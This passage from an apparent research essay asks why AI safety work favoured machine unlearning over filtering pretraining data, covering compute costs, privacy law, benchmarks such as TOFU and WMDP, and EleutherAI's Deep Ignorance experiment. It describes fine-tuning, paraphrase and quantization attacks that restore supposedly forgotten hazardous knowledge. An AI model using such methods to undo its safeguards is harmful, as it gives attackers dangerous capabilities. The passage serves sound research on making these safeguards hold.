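At 7 billion weights, the pair would take 154 days on eight A100s or 64 days on eight H100s. This is far outside the range Khandelwal and colleagues found to be common, even without failed runs or repeats. Renting H100s for the same work would cost about $34,000 at the October 2026 price, and most of the survey's respondents had no cloud budget. For a typical university group in 2024, an experiment of this size would have required a special grant, a partner with a large cluster or time on a public machine.

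## The reasons researchers give for working on unlearning

Academics could have run some filtering experiments before 2025, so the size of their clusters is not enough to establish why they worked on unlearning instead. The other evidence is what researchers have written about their reasons.

The most direct account is in EleutherAI's 2025 blog post, where O'Brien and colleagues ask why it took so long for anyone to study whether filtering can keep a capability out of a model. They answer that the cost and effort of pretraining had kept academics and non-profit groups away. Companies had the processors and the expertise, but they said little about their pretraining because they did not want to help competitors or risk copyright suits. The post adds that GPUs have since become cheaper and the software better, and it encourages researchers outside companies to take up pretraining.

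This explanation depends on company secrecy as much as on the cost of compute. If cost had been the only obstacle, companies could have published the filtering studies that universities could not afford.

### Why companies kept quiet

To describe a filter usefully, a company has to say what text it started with and how much it removed. That could help a rival copy its data or help an author sue. Yoon and colleagues cite copyright cases from 2023 against OpenAI and Meta. In the same year, Eldan and Russinovich could only report that "several sources" believed Meta had trained Llama 2 on books3, a book collection that included novels by one of the two researchers.

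An unlearning paper reveals much less about a company's training data than a paper on data filtering does. Eldan and Russinovich, who work at Microsoft, could demonstrate their method on Meta's model without describing the data behind any of Microsoft's commercial products. Even a company with plenty of GPUs would therefore have a reason to publish on unlearning if it wanted to keep its data secret.

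O'Brien and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that mentioned filtering for safety in 2025, but complain that none gave precise details of what they had filtered, how, or with what effect. Secrecy explains why companies said little about their commercial models, but it explains less well why they did not publish small experiments on public text. A company could have run a filtering experiment on a public collection of web text, as EleutherAI did, without revealing anything about its own data. Companies may have had no interest in the question, or may have run the experiments and never written them up, and an outsider cannot tell which.

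### Whose retraining is too expensive

Researchers often write, usually in the introductions to their unlearning papers, that retraining a model costs too much. Most of them mean the cost to a developer rather than to themselves, so these statements don't confirm that limited academic compute leads researchers to prefer unlearning.

Developers keep receiving requests to delete data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the problem formally. A curator holds a dataset, receives a series of requests to delete one data point each, and has to produce an updated model after each request. Unlearning is meant to spare the curator from retraining "for every deletion request", which would mean paying for a new training run each time.

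A researcher who studies filtering needs only one pair of models. At the October 2026 rental price, a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $43,000 to pretrain, so the pair would cost about $86,000. A developer who retrained the model for each of 100 requests would pay $4.3 million. Even if the model is small, a shop with thousands of customers asking it to delete their data might find it impractical to keep retraining the program that recommends its products, while a PhD student could quickly retrain the same program for an experiment.

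The complaint about retraining also predates the problem it is supposed to explain. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and are often small enough for any university to train. It describes retraining from scratch as easy to implement but too computationally demanding when the dataset is large and the model complex. One early remedy, SISA, splits the training data into parts, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines their outputs. When somebody asks for a deletion, the owner retrains only the sub-model trained on that person's data. SISA still involves retraining and is meant only to reduce the computation each request requires.

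Later papers mostly keep this meaning. *From Machine Learning to Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls retraining "impractical for frequent unlearning requests". A survey from the same year, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), says it would be "unacceptable for model providers and users". Jang and colleagues apply the argument directly to filtering. They write that removing private information from the training data would mean retraining the language model whenever someone exercised the right to have their data deleted, and that large models are "extremely costly to retrain". Eldan and Russinovich call complete retraining "time-consuming and resource-intensive" and so impractical for many applications.

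Other researchers don't say who would pay for retraining. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that retraining without the problematic data is "impractical at scale". Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, say that filtering is "challenging" and retraining "prohibitively expensive", and conclude that unlearning is a critical area of research. Both groups more likely mean the cost to developers than to universities, since they are explaining why the world needs unlearning.

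Some papers that promote unlearning as needing few resources compare it with another method of changing a pretrained model, rather than with pretraining itself. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, compare it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training such a model to give answers that people prefer. That method needs people to write good answers, whereas unlearning needs only examples of bad ones, which users and testers can supply cheaply. Yao and colleagues report better results on their alignment tests with 2% of the computing time. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same comparison.

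Researchers do sometimes mention their own costs, usually when explaining a gap in an experiment:

- Yao and colleagues say that "we cannot retrain the LLMs" to obtain models that show what correct unlearning would look like, because it is too expensive.
- Suriyakumar and colleagues left out the Harry Potter task because they had no clean Llama 2.
- Jang and colleagues wanted to compare unlearning with an earlier method that removes duplicate text before pretraining. The team behind that method had not released its models, so they used Meta's OPT models, which Meta had trained partly on other text.

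These admissions are more believable than the introductions because they expose a weakness in the authors' own work. They show that compute and access to other people's models limited what unlearning researchers could check. But all three groups had already chosen unlearning, so the admissions don't show that anyone chose it because filtering cost too much.

### Requests that arrive after training

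The developer's cost supports a different explanation of the imbalance, which is that people needed unlearning for problems that filtering could not solve.

Privacy law is the clearest reason. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and California has a similar law. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* credits this right with giving rise to the field and dates the computational problem to work by Cao and Yang in 2015, years before large language models. People can use the right long after a company has trained its model, so the company cannot know in advance whose data to filter out.

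Private information is also hard to recognise in advance. Jang and colleagues note that software can find an identity number by its format, but whether other information is private often depends on context, and people differ in what they consider private. Their example is Iruda, a Korean chatbot that led to a lawsuit in 2021 after it generated real people's home addresses and bank account numbers.

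Copyright claims can also arrive late, since an author may learn only after a model's release that it can recite their novel. Eldan and Russinovich introduced their work by asking what to do on realising that some data "needs to be removed after the LLM has already been trained". Yao and colleagues add the cases of users who withdraw consent and local rules that change often. Developers may also discover a harmful behaviour only once people start using a model.

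In all these cases, a researcher with unlimited GPUs would still have good reason to study unlearning, because the developer already has a model and filtering can help only with the next one.

The legal argument has limits even for privacy. *Machine Unlearning* (2023), another survey, calls unlearning "neither necessary nor sufficient" for guaranteeing the right to be forgotten. A company can comply by retraining or using a new dataset, and a company that uses unlearning may still have to prove that the deletion worked.

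The argument is much weaker for dangerous knowledge. The biology papers in the WMDP forget set came from a public database, and Li and colleagues chose them for their subject, not in response to deletion requests. A developer who worries about biological weapons also has that concern before training starts and can filter the next model's training data. Yoon and colleagues make the same distinction. They say that privacy and copyright require deleting specified data, while keeping a model from sharing hazardous knowledge is a matter of policy.

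The law may still have had an indirect effect. When researchers began to worry about language models and biological weapons, unlearning already had a name, methods and a community of researchers. Li and colleagues trace this history from privacy regulation to the removal of individual facts and then of whole domains. It was easier to give this community a new forget set than to start a new line of pretraining research, and that would have been true for well-funded groups too.

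### Models built by someone else

Li and colleagues' paper matters most here because it introduced the benchmark that later work on dangerous biology relied on. They considered filtering but gave two reasons for looking for other methods: users could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, and most users have no say in what goes into pretraining.

The fine-tuning objection seems odd now, since filtered models have turned out to resist fine-tuning better than unlearned ones. It made more sense for closed models, whose weights the company keeps, and Li and colleagues were mainly writing about those. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, and a customer might use this to teach it something dangerous. The company can then run unlearning on the customer's version before serving it. Filtering the pretraining data can't remove text that the customer adds later.

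Li and colleagues also suggested serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists. One pretraining run would supply both versions. With filtering, the company would have to pretrain a second model or teach the filtered one the missing virology. O'Brien and colleagues later proposed instead giving trusted users of a filtered model access to a database of the missing material.

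Researchers' focus on closed models probably made filtering look less useful than it was. Its main advantage over unlearning is tamper resistance, which matters most for open-weight models. According to O'Brien and colleagues, most work on protecting open-weight models had tried to adapt techniques designed for closed ones. Researchers who started with closed models had less reason to consider filtering, whatever their budget.

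More recently, Kale and Harris (2026) asked directly in *ConceptGuard* why anyone should unlearn rather than train safely from the start. They give three reasons. First, dangerous knowledge often enters through web-scale data or fine-tuning by third parties, where developers have little control over filtering. Second, filtering out a concept with both harmful and harmless uses would remove the harmless uses too. Third, attackers can get around refusal training, the other common safeguard. The cost of pretraining is not one of their reasons.

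The point about control is convincing for a company that builds on somebody else's checkpoint, but less so for a developer that pretrains its own models and can choose its own data. Companies build on other people's checkpoints largely because pretraining is expensive, and to that extent "we work on models that already exist" restates the compute explanation.

Researchers lacked data as well as money. Yao and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot access a language model's training data. Even with enough GPUs, Suriyakumar and colleagues could not have retrained Llama 2 on the same data minus Harry Potter, because Meta had not published that data. They would have had to train a new pair of models on public text. This was possible, since EleutherAI had released the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and models trained on it, but it would have meant giving up the well-known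 model that other unlearning papers used.

### Filtering's reputation

Researchers may also have expected filtering to fail or to do too much damage. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues list difficulties reported in earlier work. Filters make mistakes, removing text can make the remaining dataset worse, and web text comes in many languages. Moderators' cultural biases affect what they label as harmful, and the same passage can be harmful in one context and useful in another. The list also includes the high direct cost of filtering, which is separate from the cost of pretraining.

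Much of this earlier work concerned toxic or abusive language, which is harder to define than a virology protocol, but it still gave a researcher reading it in 2023 good reason to be pessimistic about filtering in general. Even the EleutherAI team (O'Brien and colleagues) was surprised that removing about a tenth of the training data did so little harm to unrelated knowledge. The team had already decided to run the experiment and had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty beforehand, so its surprise is decent evidence that researchers really were pessimistic.

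The pessimists did not always hold unlearning to the same standard. Kale and Harris reject filtering partly because it would remove harmless uses of a concept, but the unlearning methods they tested also removed harmless uses. They first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on harmful and harmless texts about the same concepts. Its answers to harmless questions then scored 0.70 for overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradient ascent on the harmful texts reduced this score to 0.09, even though the model was also trained on the harmless texts during unlearning. A model fine-tuned only on the harmless texts separated the two kinds of use better than the unlearned models did.

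Researchers may also have avoided filtering because it looked too dull to study. An unlearning researcher can invent a new training objective, while improving a filter only produces a better classifier. O'Brien and colleagues call further improvement of their own filters a "tractable engineering problem", which many academics would take as a reason to leave the work to others. This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, since people seldom write in a paper that they passed over a topic because it looked boring.

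A bad reputation for filtering would deter rich and poor groups alike, so it can explain why companies publish few filtering papers, which limited compute cannot. If reputation is the reason, interest should grow once somebody shows that filtering works, even if hardware stays the same.

### Witnesses with an interest

EleutherAI has pretrained models repeatedly without a large company's budget, so it is well placed to judge what pretraining costs. It also has reasons to favour the compute explanation. The first big study of a topic looks more important if the topic has been neglected, and the work of an organisation that pretrains models and gives them away becomes more valuable if cost caused the neglect. In the post, EleutherAI openly campaigns for more public research on pretraining.

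The surveys of academic hardware support its claim about cost, but it gives no interviews or other evidence that cost is why academics stayed away. In the same team's paper, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the field's slow progress on tamper resistance may be partly due to a "past focus on post-training techniques", but they don't say what caused this focus.

"Unstudied" is also too strong if it covers filtering in general. The paper cites work from 2021 on filtering harmful text before pretraining, and several studies that appeared at about the same time as its own. Two of those filtered out toxic and other harmful text for models with fewer than 2 billion weights. A third used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, to suppress capabilities in models of up to 500 million weights, and then tried to restore them with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning. No one had tested filtering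 out dangerous scientific knowledge in a larger model and then attacking that model at length, which is still an important gap.

Unlearning researchers also have an interest in presenting retraining as impractical, since that is the reason their field exists, so they are unlikely to dwell on cases where it would be affordable. They also have little to gain from telling a reviewer that they would have preferred a different experiment. If some of them did avoid filtering because of its cost, their papers would probably not mention it, so their silence is only weak evidence against the compute explanation.

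### What researchers with enough hardware did

The choices of researchers who had enough compute for either approach are better evidence. Eldan and Russinovich wrote one of the earliest papers on unlearning in language models, with Microsoft's backing. They also tested their method on Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights that Microsoft had trained only on synthetic text. To create a version with something to unlearn, they mixed the Harry Potter books into the data. The original Phi-1.5 was therefore close to a model trained the same way without the books, which is the kind of comparison model that university groups lacked. Eldan and Russinovich still presented their work as a way to repair a finished model, because that problem interested them.

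Yao and colleagues, who wrote that retraining was too expensive, worked at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. One of the models they used had 1.3 billion weights, and ByteDance could almost certainly afford to pretrain a model like that, since academics with four A100s could train one of nearly that size in a few weeks. Yao and colleagues may have meant that retraining larger models was too expensive, or that retraining would exceed their own project's budget, since a researcher at a rich company doesn't necessarily have free use of its GPUs.

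Li and colleagues' team included people from the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP benchmark. That is over twice the cost of renting the GPUs for a *Deep Ignorance* pair at October 2026 prices. GPUs were more expensive in 2024, and without the benchmark researchers would have had no good way to measure what a filter achieved. But a group that could raise this much money for a benchmark may have been able to afford a filtering experiment of some size.

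These three cases show that researchers could prefer unlearning for reasons other than a shortage of compute. They are weaker evidence about the typical university group, which had neither Microsoft's hardware nor $200,000.

A recent study from EPFL, a Swiss university, is more informative for such groups. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models of four sizes, from 113 million to about 1 billion weights, on text with medicine filtered out. They used one or two GPUs for the smaller models and five A100s for the largest. Every 50 training steps, they also took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical text. An attacker then needed about 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring the largest model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

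The study needed several runs at each size, but the typical respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' 2024 survey could already have trained at least one pair of the largest models. GPU access had not changed enough by November 2026 to explain why this kind of experiment appeared only then.

Other groups had since shown that filtering could work and how to test it on small models. Glarou and Jaggi cite O'Brien and colleagues' result, and they took their subject, training text and much of their measurement method from Rathi and Radford. Before that work, an academic would have had to use weeks of GPU time on an approach with a poor reputation and no established small-scale test. For models of this size, the compute needed for pretraining is a much weaker explanation for preferring unlearning than it is for models with 7 billion weights.

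## What the published unlearning papers compare and measure

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) reports a search of arXiv, the server where most machine-learning papers first appear, for "model forgetting" or any word beginning with "unlearn". As of 4 December 2024, the search found 810 papers, the oldest from 1997. More than half of them, 428, were from 2024.

Research on AI safety in general was growing at least as fast as research on unlearning. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 study, used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The model labelled 370 papers from 2024 as safety research, compared with 215 from the previous five years combined. The increase in unlearning papers in 2024 is therefore roughly what one would expect from the growth of the field, but that growth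 doesn't explain why so few of the new papers were about filtering.

The figure of 810 also overstates how much work competed with filtering, because it covers all of machine learning, including image classifiers. Reviews of unlearning in language models alone are smaller. Qiu and colleagues covered more than 180 papers, while *Unlearning Imperative* (Kang, Bui and colleagues, 2025) ended up with 70 references, three of them regulations or standards.

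| Review | What the reviewers looked for | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* | "unlearn*" or "model forgetting" | 1997 to 4 December 2024 | 810 found |
| *Machine Unlearning* (2024) | "unlearning" or "machine unlearning" | up to 7 July 2024, then only papers from after 2020 | 972 found, 261 left after screening |
| Qiu and colleagues | unlearning in language models, partly from a public reading list | since 2021 | over 180 reviewed |
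| Kang and colleagues | unlearning or forgetting, with terms for language models and for privacy or security; a second search on attacks | January 2022 to July 2025, plus older foundations | 70 references kept |

Two reviews from 2026 cover more recent work. For *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for papers since 2023 that combined "unlearn" with "LLM" or "large language model". In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) cover work up to 25 August 2026 but warn that their complete queries and screening counts are unavailable, so nobody can repeat their search.

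None of these totals separates work on dangerous knowledge from work on privacy or copyright. Of the 790 arXiv papers since 2016, 106 mention the European data protection law or the "right to be forgotten" in their abstracts, and others may mention the law only in the main text. This fits the view that deletion requests gave the field much of its purpose.

### Who wrote the papers

If a shortage of compute pushed academics towards unlearning, companies with plenty of compute should have published relatively more on filtering. The nearest thing to a test is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a survey of 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Two were about unlearning, not counting work on privacy, and filtering was not among the survey's 11 categories.

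The three companies contributed little to the unlearning literature, but there is no sign that they were writing about filtering instead. The survey also leaves out Microsoft and ByteDance, whose researchers wrote two of the early papers on unlearning in language models. It covers only published work, and companies had reasons to keep quiet about this subject.

Google DeepMind helped make unlearning popular. According to Delaney and colleagues, it ran a competition for new unlearning methods and received entries from more than a thousand teams. Far fewer teams would presumably have entered if each had needed to pretrain a large language model.

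Nobody seems to have counted unlearning papers or filtering papers by their authors' employers, but somebody could do so by extending the 2026 conference study. That study had a language model read every title and abstract, then checked the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. Its code, prompts and data are public. Its 17 topics don't include unlearning or filtering, so an extension would need to add both, and record where each paper's authors worked, how large their models were and whether they had pretrained any themselves.

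If the compute explanation is right, filtering should make up a larger share of the work of groups with more GPUs. That share should also rise as GPU time gets cheaper, and filtering papers from universities should mostly use models that fit on one server. If the share were the same however many GPUs a group had, filtering's bad reputation or the demand from privacy law would be a better explanation. Companies are a poor comparison group because they are secretive. A better comparison would be between university groups with and without time on a national supercomputer, ideally the same groups before and after they got it.

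A simple keyword search would exaggerate unlearning's lead over filtering, because almost every unlearning paper uses the word "unlearning", whereas a paper on filtering may call its subject detoxification, data curation or safe pretraining. The search would also return irrelevant papers, since many that do say "data filtering" are about removing badly written web pages.

### Older work on toxic text

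Such a search could easily miss three studies that filtered toxic text out of pretraining data well before 2025. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion weights on web text after removing the documents that an automatic classifier rated most toxic. The models wrote less toxic text but got worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects, because the classifier tended to rate such text as toxic.

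For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently selected data. Removing toxic text made a model less likely to produce it but also worse at recognising it. Longpre was at MIT, but many of the team worked at Google, which probably supplied the processors.

The third study was much cheaper. For *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared filtering with four other ways of steering a model during pretraining. Korbak was a doctoral student at the University of Sussex, working with people at New York University and Anthropic, among others. They recommended labelling undesirable text during pretraining over removing it. Their models had 124 million weights, and each saw about 3.3 billion tokens of general text. By the 6PD formula, one run takes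 about

6 × (1.24 × 10⁸) × (3.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

That is less than two hours on one H100 at the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* runs. A university machine running at a tenth of that speed would still finish within a day.

Researchers had studied filtering before 2025, and an ordinary university group could have run at least some of this work because toxicity shows up in very small models. A model with 124 million weights can produce abusive text, but it can't learn enough virology for anyone to detect the effect of filtering virology out. None of the three studies measured tamper resistance, so a reader in 2024 could learn from them how filtering affected a model's output and general abilities, but not how long those effects would last if an attacker with the weights tried to undo them.

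### What the benchmarks count as forgetting

The compute required for pretraining also affected how researchers measured unlearning. By the strict definition, an unlearned model should match a reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten. If the model learned that data in pretraining, building the reference requires another pretraining run. Benchmark designers could either find a substitute that took less compute or evaluate without a reference.

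*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on 200 invented authors, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, who wrote *Promise by the Seine*. Researchers fine-tune a released model on 20 questions and answers about each author, then try to make it forget some of the authors, say ten. Because the released model had no earlier training on these authors, researchers can make a reference model for comparison by fine-tuning a second copy on the other 190, without pretraining a new one.

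Fine-tuning on the 3,800 question-and-answer pairs about the remaining authors takes very little compute. If each pair is 100 tokens long and the model goes through them all five times, the total is 1.9 million tokens, which would take about 13 minutes on one GPU at the fine-tuning speed O'Brien and colleagues reported.

With a reference available, TOFU can be scored strictly. For every question about a forgotten author, the researcher calculates a "truth ratio", which compares the probability the model gives to the correct answer with the probabilities it gives to wrong ones. Doing this for both models produces two sets of ratios. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between them,

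D = maxₓ |Fᵤ(x) − Fᵣ(x)|

where Fᵤ(x) is the fraction of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most x, and Fᵣ(x) is the same fraction for the reference. A small gap gives a high p-value, which means that the test could not tell the models apart. An unlearned model gains nothing here by finding the right answer less plausible than an ignorant model would, because that also widens the gap.

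However, the method works only for knowledge that researchers have just added to the model themselves. Kang and colleagues point out that the truth-ratio test applies only to models first fine-tuned on TOFU's invented data. A few pages about Al-Kuwaiti, learned in minutes, may be much easier to remove than virology learned from thousands of documents during pretraining. The reference model also provides no evidence about pretraining filters, since both models come from the same pretraining run.

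The MUSE benchmark also has a retrained reference model, but only part of the score depends on it, as Yoon and colleagues describe. To test for privacy leaks, researchers try to work out from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given text, and compare their success rate with their success rate on the reference. To test whether the model still retains the text, they use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording reappears in the same order in the model's output. They count a lower ROUGE-L score as better, without comparing it to the reference.

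RWKU and WMDP have no retrained reference model. RWKU tests whether a model can forget real, well-known people. Building a reference for forgetting Stephen King would mean finding every passage about him in the pretraining data, including reviews and coverage of film adaptations, and pretraining again without them. WMDP would require the same for hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Both benchmarks instead measure how badly the model does on questions about the target.

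### Why failing to answer scores well

Without a reference, a researcher has to decide how a model never trained on the data would behave. Yoon and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to assume, as researchers usually do, that such a model would get everything wrong. A model never trained on Harry Potter could still continue a passage in reasonable English, and some of its words would match the original, so its ROUGE score would be above zero. A model trained to say "I don't know" whenever Hogwarts comes up would score close to zero and so appear to have forgotten more, even though it behaves less like a model never trained on the books.

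WMDP-Bio has the same problem. Researchers treat 25%, the score for random guessing, as the target. But a model that had never seen the hazardous papers could still rule out some answers with ordinary biology, or gain points by picking the longest answer, so the correct target for unlearning is probably above 25%. Nobody could say how far above until somebody trained a model without the papers. A method that pushed the score down to 25% may have damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

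Benchmarks partly guard against this by also scoring a model on material it should retain, so a model that refuses everything fails. But one that refuses only on the forbidden subject can still do very well. Yoon and colleagues describe the result as a feedback loop in which "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable suppression of the answers a benchmark tests. As an example of what this misses, they describe a model trained on someone's mathematical reasoning without permission. If the model can no longer answer the questions in that dataset but still solves similar ones, the training still affects it.

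Compute explains only some of this. It is a good explanation for the missing reference models in RWKU and WMDP, but Yoon and colleagues also cite later papers that used TOFU without its reference model and judged success by whether the unlearned model failed to reproduce the answers. Leaving it out saved those researchers only a fine-tuning run of perhaps 15 minutes. They may have found a single forgetting score easier to report, or followed what other papers did.

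Whether a low score is good evidence of unlearning depends on the purpose. Shankar and colleagues match each kind of unwanted knowledge to the depth of forgetting it requires. For copyright, they think suppression is enough, because the harm lies in the model reciting the text. A low ROUGE score is decent evidence of suppression, at least under ordinary prompting. For hazardous knowledge, they require true forgetting, equivalent to retraining without the material, and a low WMDP score is poor evidence of that.

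### Bringing the knowledge back

Researchers soon found that much of this forgetting was shallow. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models a little further on text related to what they had supposedly forgotten, and the knowledge largely came back. This happened with invented authors, Harry Potter and hazardous subjects, and after several unlearning methods. More aggressive unlearning made recovery harder in some tests.

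Hu and colleagues kept the answers out of the new text so that the models could not learn them from it. In one Harry Potter test, the excerpts never mentioned Hermione Granger, but the model still recovered her name. They conclude that existing methods suppress a model's outputs without robustly removing the knowledge.

Other groups reached the same conclusion in other ways, many of them from 2024 onwards. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which supposedly forgotten material resurfaced when researchers paraphrased a question or asked it in another language. It could also resurface after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory and is unrelated to the forgotten subject. None of these tests needed a large cluster, and researchers with enough compute to unlearn something usually had enough to check whether it was still there.

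Yet most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send the model prompts, according to Shankar and colleagues. This leaves out the most important attacker for an open-weight model, one who can modify its weights. Xu and colleagues compared the tests behind several prominent benchmarks and found that they focus much more on effectiveness and general usefulness than on whether the removal lasts. They also found that unlearning that appears successful can fail a test for recovery.

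### The comparison nobody could make cheaply

These experiments showed that further training easily restored the knowledge removed from unlearned models, but not whether it would be harder to teach that knowledge to a filtered model. Testing this requires giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge and measuring how quickly it reaches the same level. In their 2026 review, Xu and colleagues recommend this kind of control, in which the reference model gets every treatment the unlearned model gets.

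In TOFU, the control is a model trained without the data to be forgotten, and producing it takes only another short fine-tuning run. For hazardous biology, the control is a model pretrained on filtered data, and pretraining it takes hundreds of times as long as attacking it. A university group could therefore attack many released models without ever pretraining a filtered one for comparison.

Unlearning papers mainly compared unlearning methods with one another, so a new method could rank first by withstanding slightly more fine-tuning than RMU, and readers couldn't tell how close the best score was to what was possible. Hu and colleagues, for example, tested gradient ascent and several related methods on the released models Llama-2-7b, Zephyr-7b-beta, Llama-3-8b and the smaller Phi-1.5. These models were a reasonable choice because other papers had used them, which made results easier to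 compare. Nobody seems to have counted the models used across the whole literature. The best indication is Suriyakumar and colleagues' remark that most earlier studies used models about the size of Llama 2 7B.

A 2024 survey by Delaney and colleagues, written partly to help funders decide which safety research to support, shows what a well-informed reader could believe at the time. They write that unlearning had brought a model close to random guessing on hazardous questions with minimal losses elsewhere. In a footnote, they call filtering "likely to be less effective" because a model might infer the dangerous information from clues in the remaining text, and because removing too much data might impair its general abilities.

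Both reasons were plausible and could have been tested, but the footnote cites no experiments. The unlearning papers may not be the only source of this view. Delaney and colleagues could have reached it by thinking about how language models generalise, and older studies of toxic text had reported real drawbacks to filtering. Still, they probably wouldn't have had to guess if a published comparison had existed.

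### Whether the work was wasted

Unlearning researchers found the weakness in their method themselves, which is a good reply to the charge that they spent years on the wrong one. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, published in January 2025, lists what unlearning might not be able to do and says that some areas may need alternative approaches. For example, it warns that a model could combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose. That applies to filtering as well, so an unlearning paper raised an important objection to filtering before most people had any filtering results to apply it to.

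The unlearning experiments also produced tools for studying pretraining data filtering. To test filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues took their questions and expert-labelled papers from WMDP, and the fine-tuning attack was already an established way to look for hidden knowledge. A field with little money should probably try the one-hour experiment first, and there was little apparent reason to pay for pretraining before the cheaper methods had visibly failed.

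This reply is more convincing for the studies that attacked unlearning than for the many papers proposing new methods. In mid-2026, after another year and a half of proposals, Shankar and colleagues still found that none of the three families of methods they reviewed achieved true forgetting. Some of those proposals were useful for privacy or copyright, and repeated failures are informative up to a point. But researchers learned much less from the tenth method that lost its effect under fine-tuning than from the first, and they could not tell from it whether the problem was unlearning or the whole idea of keeping knowledge out of a model.

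## The filtering experiment by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute

*Deep Ignorance* was the first large experiment that could separate those two possibilities. O'Brien and colleagues released it in August 2025 and published a revised version in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They pretrained models with and without text about dangerous biology, applied circuit breaking to some of the finished models, and attacked them all in the same way. The filtered models picked up the knowledge much more slowly than the others. If they had picked it up just as quickly, keeping knowledge out of an open-weight model would have seemed hopeless with either method.

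### A word list and a classifier

The first stage of the filter is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. To make it, the team had Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, search 15,231 papers from the WMDP forget set for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. Llama then checked each term again for relevance to biological risk. The team counted each term's occurrences in the forget-set papers and in general biology papers, and kept the term only if at least 40% were in the forget-set papers. The final list includes "filoviruses" and "canarypox virus", but also "bioinformatics" and "firefly luciferase", a glowing protein that biologists use as a marker in many experiments.

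The search flags any document with two or more of these terms, and the rest go straight into the training data. It runs quickly on ordinary CPUs and cleared about 92% of the 410 million documents in the pretraining text. When the team tested the blocklist on labelled documents, it flagged 98% of those with proxy knowledge, but more than half of the documents it flagged had none.

The second stage decides which flagged documents to keep. It uses ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 documents to recognise proxy knowledge. Almost all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the team had another model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, in case the same knowledge appeared on the web in those forms. The team also added about 75,000 flagged web documents that Llama had labelled. The filter drops a flagged document if the classifier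 gives any part of it more than a 1.05% chance of containing proxy knowledge.

The team's two main filters treat the pretraining text, the first 500 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, in the same way. Both drop every document that a keyword search flags, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filters differ only in annealing, the final stage of training on selected text. The strong filter is simpler because it has no classifier. It again drops every flagged document, and it removed 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter uses a classifier at this stage and removed 4.96%.

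Much of the removed text was harmless. Llama classified only about 11% of the flagged web documents it checked as containing proxy knowledge, so perhaps nine in ten web documents the strong filter removed were false positives. Even the weak filter removed an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19 and a news report on oil prices during the pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen to remove too much rather than too little.

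### Models that differ only in their data

The models all have 6.9 billion weights and the same architecture as the largest Pythia model in Khandelwal and colleagues' timings. They all trained with the same settings on the same number of tokens. To make up for the missing documents, the team trained the filtered models twice on a small part of the remaining text. In the weak filter's annealing text, the team replaced the dropped documents with ones that the blocklist flagged but the classifier did not, which kept the share of scientific writing about the same.

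This matching allows a causal claim, according to *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's page for the released models. Llama 3.1 8B scores 72% on WMDP-Bio and OLMo 2 7B, another open model, scores 67%, but the gap could come from differences in training data, length of training or engineering choices. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter is the only deliberate difference between the models, so it is the most likely cause of any large difference in their scores.

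Each filter had only one training run, so a small difference could be due to chance. But chance is very unlikely to explain why all five fully trained filtered models, which came from three separate pretraining runs, scored below the unfiltered model on both tests of dangerous knowledge.

The experiment shows the effect of removing all the filtered documents together, including a lot of ordinary medicine and biology, so it is harder to tell which of them mattered. A third version of the filter, which the team called extra weak, used the classifier throughout and dropped a flagged document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge. This removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents, yet it eliminated about 60% of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing on the harder of the two tests. A small set of documents therefore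 seems to supply much of this knowledge, although the cruder filters removed more of it.

### Scores before any attack

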